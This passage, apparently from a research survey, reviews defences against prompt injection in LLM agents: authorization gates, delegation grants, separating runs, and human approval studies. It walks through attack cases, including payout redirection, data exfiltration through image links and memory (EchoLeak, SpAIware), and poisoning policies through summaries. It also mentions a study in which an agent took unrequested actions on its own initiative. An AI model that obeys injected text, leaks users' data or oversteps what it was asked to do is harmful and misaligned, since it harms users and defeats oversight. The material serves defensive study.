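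The setting mattered even more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that the same kind of attack on the same model failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. An operator therefore learns little about the risk to an agent that controls a whole computer from the attack success rate against one that only edits code.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and may be able to practise on a private copy of the same agent before writing to the victim.

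### Attackers who adapt

The success rate of known attacks puts no upper limit on how often an attacker could succeed with new ones designed against the same defence. In ordinary reliability testing, an engineer can sample the conditions a machine will meet and estimate how often it will fail. An attacker chooses the conditions and looks for ones the engineer did not test.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues overcame twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

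The finding shows that a low score can reflect a weak test, but it is older than every model in the table, so it does not show that today's models are equally weak. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train GPT-6 Astra and to measure its resistance to injection, so it is unclear how well the model would resist an attacker that uses other methods. OpenAI's jailbreak tests handle this problem better, because half of the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also had an outside tester, Gray Swan, test Astra's resistance to injection.

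*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses adaptive attacks in its routine evaluation. The coding result for Fable 5 also comes from adaptive attacks. Such tests are more informative than a fixed list of attacks, but their results depend on the testers' skill and patience, so a better attacker may succeed more often.

### Resistance as one layer

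Supporters of training can accept all this and reply that imperfect resistance is still useful alongside other defenses. Google presents adversarial training and model hardening as parts of a "defense-in-depth strategy" that also includes threat analysis and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

The laboratories mostly claim no more than this. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most robust model to prompt injection so far. Both are comparisons with the company's own earlier models. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google's security team does not expect to "solve" indirect injection and move on. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved,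 which is close to the NCSC's position. Anthropic makes the strongest claim, describing Opus 5 as nearly immune within Anthropic's own software.

Resistance makes the other layers of defence more useful, because an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves more traces than one who needs a single email. David C recommends that operators watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it, although an attacker who has practised elsewhere leaves fewer traces.

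A second layer adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the first. If a model lets through 0.21% of attacks and a classifier catches 90% of those, only 0.021% get past both. But the classifier is often a language model too, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both. In the computer test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the breach rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a much smaller improvement than in the browser tests.

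The guards-and-vault argument also assumes that a vault exists. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, trusted and untrusted text share one context, and the software enforces file-access limits at the same privilege level at which it processes input. An attacker who gains control at that level may also bypass those limits.

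## Checking every action outside the model

When an LLM agent sends an email or moves money, the model only produces text that names a tool and the values to use, and ordinary software then runs the tool. Supporters of external checks think the fault lies in that software, because it treats a well-formed tool call as an authorized one. They would let the model propose any action, but have code that the model cannot influence decide whether the action runs.

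AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises developers to "treat the LLM as an untrusted actor". A check outside the model then stops the same harmful call whether it was caused by an injection, a backdoor in the model or a mistake.

Surapani and colleagues regard training as a useful first filter because it reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions. But a trained model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor. Training also rewards a proxy for what the designers wanted, so what the model learns to pursue does not reliably match what its user authorized.

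### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Developers already limit agents by choosing which tools to offer them. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", though "capability" here does not refer to Hardy's tokens. Per-call authorization checks whether a particular call, with its specific values, is allowed for this user and session. Checking the format of a call is not enough, because a format check can reject a payment whose amount is a word but will accept an attacker's account number if it is well formed.

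Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three products for building agents, looking for code that checks the values in a tool call against a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check fails. The products were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the three had such code by default.

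LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these are not a mandatory check that can block it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex tells the model but does not record a security event. Stripe's toolkit limits which kinds of action an agent can take, and the operator's access key can limit them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other payment details that the model supplies.

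These findings apply to the products' defaults. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. Stripe's remote server, which the audit did not cover, may check more. But a developer who connects a payment tool and relies on the defaults has built a confused deputy. The defaults lacked the kind of check that Meta blamed for the Instagram takeovers, which was whether an email address belonged to the account.

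### ScopeGate on a payout request

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and uses no language model to reach its decisions. In the demonstration, an agent that works for a merchant proposes to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A fixed output stood in for the compromised model, and the payment system was a mock-up. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate checks the same call in this order:

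1. Scope: ScopeGate looks for the tool in the operator's policy. The tool for changing payout accounts is there, so the call continues. A tool missing from the policy would fail here.
2. Authorization: ScopeGate compares the account with the operator's list of verified accounts. The list contains only the merchant's own account, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling: A call with the correct account would reach this check, which applies to tools that make payments or refunds. The amount *a* must be a finite number with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the operator's ceiling. A change of account moves no money, so the call would continue.
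4. Idempotency: If the policy requires it, trusted software must have supplied a key that identifies the request. This limits the damage if an agent repeats the same payment.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and it treats any error as a denial.

The money check in an early prototype refused amounts above the ceiling. But the special value NaN ("not a number") does not count as greater than anything, so a payment of NaN passed until the test suite exposed the error. Ordinary code can be wrong too, but a developer can find and remove such an error more easily than a weakness in a trained model.

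The finished version of ScopeGate blocked all 48 fixed bypass attempts, which included altered tool names, invisible characters and odd amounts. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Nine other attempts were malformed and two were harmless. In ten benign cases, ScopeGate allowed everything it should have.

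These numbers are small enough that, if the attempts were random samples, the results would be compatible with a true bypass rate of up to 10% and a false-denial rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. Mellafe Zuvic also wrote both the gate and the fixed attacks. The design is more persuasive than the test results because anyone can read the rules and work out what they will allow.

Payouts are an easy case, however, because the merchant knows the correct account in advance. An operator can hardly list every acceptable web search or every sentence an agent might put in an email.

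AWS has sold a similar control since 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and allows only those that a policy permits. One example policy allows a bulk discount only for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. An attacker who got the model to report a false quantity could meet the quantity condition, unless the discount tool checked the actual order.

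Surapani and colleagues recommend checking actions at several points because each position has a weakness. Software close to the model has more information about the user's task but is easier to bypass. The service that holds the data can enforce a refusal, but it often receives only a valid credential.

### Where the policy comes from

An attacker who can change the policy does not need to bypass the check. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from model output at any stage, including when the operator first writes it. If the agent could set its own limits, an injection that put the attacker's account in a call could also add that account to the verified list.

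Other designers let a model write the policy but try to keep hostile text away from that model. AWS lets administrators describe their rules in ordinary language, and an LLM translates them into Cedar, a policy language. Automated tools then check the policy for errors such as nonexistent tools, contradictory conditions, and rules that allow everything. These checks may not catch a consistent rule that differs from what the administrator meant. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model call writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, so the policy can be tailored to each task. That call receives no untrusted content.

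Keeping that input clean is difficult. When a long conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software replaces the earlier turns with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. An authorization system that derives its policy from the latest user message would then treat the summary as the user's own words.

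In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and gave a different account number as plain data, with no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and in 59% when a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the policy. Policies derived from the user's messages never allowed that payment.

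The experiment used a modified version of Progent, an existing authorization system. The original version writes its policy once per session, so a later summary cannot change the policy, but it also does not adapt to new requests. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

Fei and colleagues propose tagging each user message when it arrives and carrying it word for word across compaction. The policy writer then receives either all of the user's messages or nothing, while the agent still reads the summary. With this method, no attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. An attacker can still cause refusals by tampering with the stored messages.

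### Authority that can only shrink

A policy can be correct for each agent and still fail when one agent hands work to another. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a read-only task became a payment because the first agent did not pass its restriction to the finance agent. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore requires that the authority used at every step be cryptographically traceable to a grant from a person.

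Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, put this idea into a monitor that keeps a record of each agent's authority, which they call a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p is its purpose, L is the set of data labels it may handle, O is the set of operations it may perform, and S is the set of destinations to which it may send data. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. An agent with grant G can give another agent a grant G′ only if

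p′ falls within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d.

For the invoice task, O would include reading and sending the user a summary, but not paying. Whatever instructions the email contained, the first agent could not give the finance agent a right to pay, because DelegateGuard would block the grant before the finance agent did anything. This works only if the finance agent has no payment credential of its own that bypasses the monitor, since such a credential would again give it ambient authority.

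When a user cancels a task, DelegateGuard also revokes every grant derived from it. This matters when a worker agent starts late and has not been notified of the cancellation. Of ten test actions, five came after a cancellation and five sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. A simple list of permitted destinations allowed all ten, and DelegateGuard denied them all.

The second system, AgentCap, issues a signed token for each approved action. In one example from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. If an agent passes its authority to another, the new token must be for the same action and resource, and cannot last longer or cover more calls. AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% of its current value at each denial or abnormal result. After three in a row, the score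 is 0.27 and AgentCap withdraws all the agent's authority.

These limits don't help if the finance agent is allowed to make payments and an email changes the recipient. AgentCap checks where protected values came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content, and allows it if the user also named that recipient. The same rule would block payment of a genuine invoice from a new supplier, unless the account number also appeared in a trusted record.

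Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures how well tool-using agents do their tasks and resist injection, and InjecAgent is a similar collection of attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss in tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
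| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The reductions are large, and the checks take less than a fifth of a millisecond. But each test ran only once, and none of the attackers adapted to AgentCap. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks, whereas a company would have to write them for tasks it could not fully foresee. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to change the agent's answer, which AgentCap does not check. The others used values that the policy did not protect, or arrived through fields that nobody had marked as untrusted.

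DelegateGuard depends just as much on its policy. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor enforced the grants correctly.

### Permitted destinations that outsiders can see

Even a well-written grant can let an agent leak secret data. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and the history of the grant, but ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. If a destination is both permitted and visible to an outsider, then in at least one run the monitor will let arbitrary secret content reach it (Proposition 1).

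The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows to that destination and replaces its content with a secret, leaving everything else the same. Because the monitor's decision does not depend on the content, the monitor allows the new message too, and the outsider can read the secret.

One of the five test workflows had this weakness. Its agent knew of an undisclosed vulnerability, and its job was to review code and post comments on a public site. With agents built on a small open model, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, all of them in code review. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so every attack on the code-review agent succeeded despite DelegateGuard. The overall leak rate of 20% therefore depends on the share of tested workflows that had a public destination, which was one in five, and is not the chance that a typical workflow will leak.

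A web search is also a permitted destination that outsiders can see, so Proposition 1 applies to OpenAI's sales agent. The operator may approve the search tool and the search provider, but a monitor that ignores the query cannot tell a company's name from a customer's private details. In EchoLeak, the private data left in the address of an image in Copilot's answer, and a check on tool calls does not examine answers. ScopeGate does not cover text returned to the user either.

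A monitor could also inspect the content. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a filter that blocked every message containing the secret. It stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks had to send the same data to the user or to an internal record. The test was also easier than real use, because the filter looked for a planted marker, while a real secret can be paraphrased. The researchers recommend using grants to control who may act, and content checks or explicit release rules for destinations that outsiders can see.

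### What a signature proves

Signatures seem able to separate genuine instructions from hostile ones. Trusted software could sign each record it adds to an agent's memory, and the agent would never see unsigned text. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested such a system, using a code computed from a secret key as the signature. The system rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model read them. Leong points out that any correctly working check would reject these records, so the result does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

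The harder case was a hostile request inside a validly signed record. This can happen when a trusted program collects a stranger's text and signs it along with the rest of the record. The signature correctly shows which program supplied the record, but not whether anyone with authority made the request in it.

In these trials, the software running the agent held a token for deleting files in one folder. When the signed record contained a request for a deletion in that folder, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials. The gate blocked all 83 attempts to delete anything elsewhere, including 34 that went through a link from the permitted folder. The gate thus limited the damage to one folder, but it could not distinguish deletions there that the user wanted from those an attacker had induced.

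Fei and colleagues prove a related limit for any system that judges records by their text alone. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value, such as an account number, from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker imitates genuine invoices perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept forged invoices as often as real ones. A better model would not help. A signature from a known supplier can break the tie, but only if the operator has decided to let that supplier choose where the money goes.

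### Permitted actions that add up

Checking each call separately can also miss harm caused by several calls together. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that no single source disclosed. A monitor that tracks earlier calls can prevent some of this, for example by blocking outgoing email after the agent has read a sensitive file. AgentCap forbids holding certain permissions at the same time.

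*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that is harder to catch. A scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user has an appointment on Monday and is free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless alone, because the user is free on that day. But an outsider who knows the pattern can infer from the offer why the user is busy on Monday.

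To rule this out, any two runs t and t′ must satisfy a condition:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive context. D selects the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to reveal, here the free times. The term α(obs(t)) is what the agent discloses, reduced to the details that matter for the policy. Two runs that differ only in information the agent must not reveal should therefore produce the same disclosure.

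A single run always meets this condition because it matches itself. So a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never flag such a leak, however good its model or rules are. Nine language models approved almost everything when they judged each action in one such example separately, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

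An operator who accepts false alarms could instead block every message once the agent has read the reasons for the appointments. That would stop the leak, but also most of the assistant's useful work. For this task, a calendar tool that returned only free and busy times would be simpler, since the agent cannot reveal reasons it hasn't read.

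## Keeping external content and private data in separate runs

Developers can apply the idea behind the free-and-busy calendar tool to a whole run, meaning a stretch of work in which the model keeps what it reads in a single context. They divide the work so that no run combines external content, private data and a way to send data out. Then even if the model obeys an attacker's instruction, it leaks nothing, because a run that contains the attacker's text lacks either the private data or a way to send it out.

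Separation protects private data regardless of how often the model resists an attack. An attacker who sends enough hostile emails will probably get one past even a well-trained model, but no number of emails can extract private data from a run that has none. The operator also does not need to write a policy that distinguishes safe search queries from harmful ones. Before a run starts, anyone can read its list of connected tools and check whether they combine external content with private data.

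### Rules for what a run may combine

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to external content and a way to send data out all at once. He counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to send data to an attacker, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. His advice is aimed at people who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools from different suppliers. A vendor can close a leak in its own product but can't control what happens when a user adds someone else's email tool. GitHub's MCP server provided the whole combination by itself, because it could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes for anyone to see.

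Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
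- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent's actions need approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with Email-Bot, an imaginary inbox assistant that receives a spam email with instructions to forward the user's private messages.

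| Properties kept | How Email-Bot avoids the leak | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads only emails from trustworthy senders | An internal coding agent that filters its sources by author |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | A web research agent whose browser holds no saved session data |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks before booking and does not open addresses it composed itself |

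The last row restricts property C without removing it. Email-Bot still sends email, so the protection depends on the recipient list or the person's attention. Filtering by trusted sender is also imperfect, because a friend can forward a stranger's message.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule as the best practical advice then available, but he soon added to the post that Meta's diagram wrongly marked the pair A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text controls what it deletes or publishes. Meta presents the rule as a defence against the most serious consequences of injection, and warns that it does not replace other precautions such as giving an agent as few privileges as possible.

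David C cites a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges fall to those of that party. In the notation of Gallo's four conditions, an agent D that has read text from parties U₁ to Uₖ may use only the privileges in

Priv(D) ∩ Priv(U₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(Uₖ)

Once the agent has read the attacker's text, it can no longer use any privilege the attacker lacks. This rule therefore covers deletions and payments as well as leaks. It is also severe, because an agent that has read one email from a stranger can do no more than that stranger could.

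Even so, the rule controls only the agent's later calls. If the agent has already read a customer's record when it opens a hostile page, losing access to the database does not remove the record from its context. The agent could still send the record out in a web request, because strangers are allowed to make those. The context must therefore also be free of private data when the external content arrives.

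### The customer-records agent in two calls

OpenAI advises splitting the work into stages in this order. In the customer-records example, the model would search the web and write notes in the first call. In the second, it would combine the notes with the records and have no access to web search.

Suppose the first call opens the attacker's page. The model may follow the hidden text and search for whatever the attacker wants, but it has no customer record to put in the query. The hostile text can still affect the second call through the notes, because the model that wrote them had read it. In the second call, the model may open records the task doesn't require, but it cannot send them out through a search. Because this call contains both external content and private data, its safety depends entirely on having no way to send data out.

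Developers can easily overlook a route by which private data can leak. OpenAI warns them to screen links in the results before opening them or passing them to users, because a web address can contain data from the model's context. The warning covers image links, which were the route by which data left Copilot in EchoLeak. The program that displays the second call's answer must therefore not load external images, and the salesperson should not receive unscreened links. OpenAI also tells developers to connect only MCP servers that they operate or have audited, since whoever runs a server sees the queries sent to it.

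Staging does not make the notes accurate. An attacker can exaggerate a company's finances on a page, and the false figure can pass through the notes into the sales team's assessment. Meta likewise lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the outcomes the Rule of Two does not prevent.

The order of the calls is a harder problem. The agent in the example reads a person's record first because the record contains the name it needs to look up. If the web research has to come first, someone must supply the names. A salesperson could type in a company's name, which discloses little, although a search provider that sees forty such names learns a good deal about the seller's plans. Sometimes a useful query depends on more sensitive information, such as a complaint in the customer's file, and there may be no harmless way to word it.

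Reversing the calls so that the agent reads the private record first does not help if the second call inherits that record. Meta accepts that an agent can safely change configuration within a session, but its example is a one-way switch in which the agent uses the web first, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Meta describes the attack as a chain from A to B to C, but private data is just as exposed if the agent reads it before the hostile page, as in the customer-records example.

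For developers who must start with private data, OpenAI suggests a second LLM that examines each outgoing call and blocks it if it appears to leak anything. This monitor is useful, but it is a classifier, so the developer is again relying on a defense that stops leaks only with some probability.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A useful agent often has to reveal some private information to outsiders, which makes it difficult to define what separation should prevent. Computer scientists call a system noninterferent if nothing an observer sees depends on the secret inputs. A calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free would fail this test, because its answers depend on the user's private calendar.

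*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a different standard, called relative security. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in external content. The real agent passes if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak. Nobody has to write a list of permitted disclosures, because the standard permits whatever the task would disclose without an injection.

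To define a leak, let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible values of the user's secrets. Two runs t₁ and t₂ leak the difference between them if

Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)

Here Sec(t) is the secret data in run t, Act(t) is the content the attacker supplies, and Obs(t) is what the attacker observes. The attacker supplies the same content in both runs but observes different results, so it can tell the secrets apart. For the real agent to pass, the reference agent must also have two runs that distinguish σ₁ from σ₂, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent different content.

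Dongol tests the definition on 25 small agents. In one, Leaky Summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. A hostile email makes the model fetch an address that contains the account number. Two runs with different account numbers then produce different requests, while the reference agent sends nothing, so Leaky Summariser fails. The same agent would pass if it had only the inbox or only the fetch tool.

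The only change in Fenced Summariser is that the monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing. Alice's task is unaffected because it never required a fetch.

Three other agents can send messages. The plan for each includes a lock that disables sending for the rest of the run, and it matters when that lock takes effect.

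| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected call could send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle Fence | Email, lock, secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, email | Nothing |

Under Middle Fence, the agent loses the ability to send data before it reads the secret. But it may remember private data from an earlier session, and an injected call can send that data before sending is locked. OpenAI's staged calls carry the same risk. A developer who pastes customer details into the prompt of the first call has put private data in a run that can reach the web.

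Two more agents show which disclosures the definition allows. In Meeting Reply, Alice lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but tells the agent to send the calendar, and the model follows the instruction. The definition allows this disclosure because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine meeting request. In Reset Code, the agent also has a private reset code, and the injection makes it add the code to the reply. No email would make the reference agent reveal the code, so Reset Code violates the definition.

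Siu and colleagues would count the email in Meeting Reply as an injection, since the agent did something Alice had not authorised. Dongol measures what the attacker learns, and so leaves out attacks that make an agent do something, such as delete an inbox, without revealing anything.

The definition can also be too permissive. In Dongol's example, a reference agent tells an outsider whether a guess at a secret is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still passes, because the attacker could have told any two possible secrets apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Yet it reveals far more than a single guess would. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects the real agent because it fixes the attacker's guess without regard to the secret.

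### The fence theorem

Dongol generalises Fenced Summariser into a theorem. If a monitor responds to the agent's first read of external content by permanently revoking every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure, whichever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The theorem also gives the stricter, uniform version of this security. Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the result.

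The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent. They differ only when the real agent's model makes an injected call. The monitor denies that call with no visible effect, so the reference agent can wait while it happens. Both agents then take the same next step of the plan under the same monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both.

The theorem applies to an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. Each injection can trigger only one call, although that call can include any secret in memory. The theorem also assumes that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's response. This is a simplification, because a real LLM's next action can depend on everything in its context. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must also eventually stop following injections.

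Dongol lists seven further conditions that a deployed system has to meet:

1. A trusted program runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or alter a step.
2. The model can reach tools and outside sources only through the monitor.
3. External content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
4. Denied calls have no effect that the attacker can see.
5. The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user an answer must not load an outside image, for example.
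6. A new session clears everything the model has retained from external content.
7. The attacker cannot write to sources that the plan treats as trusted. A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations does not qualify.

OpenAI's customer-records agent does not meet the theorem's conditions because the model chooses its searches as it works, whereas Dongol requires a plan fixed before any external content arrives. He also excludes tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The theorem supports the reasoning behind staged calls, but it does not prove that a deep research agent is safe.

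Fencing off the tools that an injection might call does not stop an injection that changes stored data instead. In an agent called Poisoned Variable, the plan already includes a step that sends the attacker's own email back to the attacker. The injection replaces the stored email with a secret, so that step leaks the secret without the injection making any call. A sandbox that discards the injection's changes stops this attack.

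Relative security also does not guarantee that an agent is useful. A monitor that denies every call passes, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can do nothing either. If Alice's task includes a reply to the email, a fence on sending blocks her reply in both agents, so the comparison shows no loss. An operator must therefore measure completed tasks separately. In the GitHub example, a fence on publishing changes would stop a malicious issue from exposing private code, but it would also stop the agent from publishing the fix its user requested.

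An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs the tools that the monitor removed. In Stale Loop, the monitor restores the sending tool when the next day's report arrives, but the previous day's email is still in the context, and the model then obeys it. Session Loop avoids this by starting a new session with an empty context before the monitor restores the tool.

Clearing the visible conversation may not be enough, because stored memory can carry an attacker's text into a separate session. Dongol models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a web page or document led ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into later conversations and leaked the user's messages through image addresses. The defense works again if the monitor treats stored memory as external content and revokes the tools when the agent loads it. Notes that pass from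 OpenAI's first call to its second need the same treatment.

### Approval after external content arrives

Some tasks require the agent to send a message or make a payment after it has read a stranger's text. A person can approve these actions as exceptions, but the protection this gives depends on exactly what the person approves.

In Dongol's Tool Approval, when Alice approves a reply to an email, the monitor lets the agent make one call to the sending tool but does not check what the call contains. If the model obeys an injection after Alice approves but before the plan sends her reply, the injected call sends her private data to the attacker. That call also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted.

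Call Approval ties permission to the exact contents of the message. An injected call can succeed only if it sends the same reply that Alice approved, so the attacker receives nothing new. An attacker who can time the messages can still detect when the private data happens to be identical to the reply, because the injected call then succeeds and the message arrives one step early. For most users, this small leak matters far less than the open permission in Tool Approval.

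OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises that approving a familiar service does not mean approving every action it offers. It recommends that reviewers see an action's effect, the resource it affects and its destination. It adds that even when a reviewer approves an outgoing message, sensitive data the agent has already read may still escape by another permitted route.

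Even the exact contents of a call can mislead a careful reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer cannot see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

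Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer made twelve decisions using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact contents of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
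| Exact contents, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more information made fewer mistakes, but those using the best screen still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The summary had an adjusted advantage of 7.9 percentage points over the log, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Only 20 people used each screen, and they did not experience the boredom of a job in which nearly every request is harmless.

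In a separate test without people, the same team's monitor tracked where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction. It cut completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. With the monitor on, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. For restrictions that software can check, an automatic block therefore seems a better first defence than a prompt.

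People outside the software industry also approved many actions that they had not asked for. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of these unrequested actions, or 32% excluding a popular and fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. The agent took the unrequested actions on its own initiative, so the study tests human supervision and not resistance to an attacker.

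Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the extra actions that the agent asked about. This group saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for those who reviewed everything, so the number of prompts alone does not explain why people approve too much. The comparison is imperfect because the group's own rules determined which prompts they saw.

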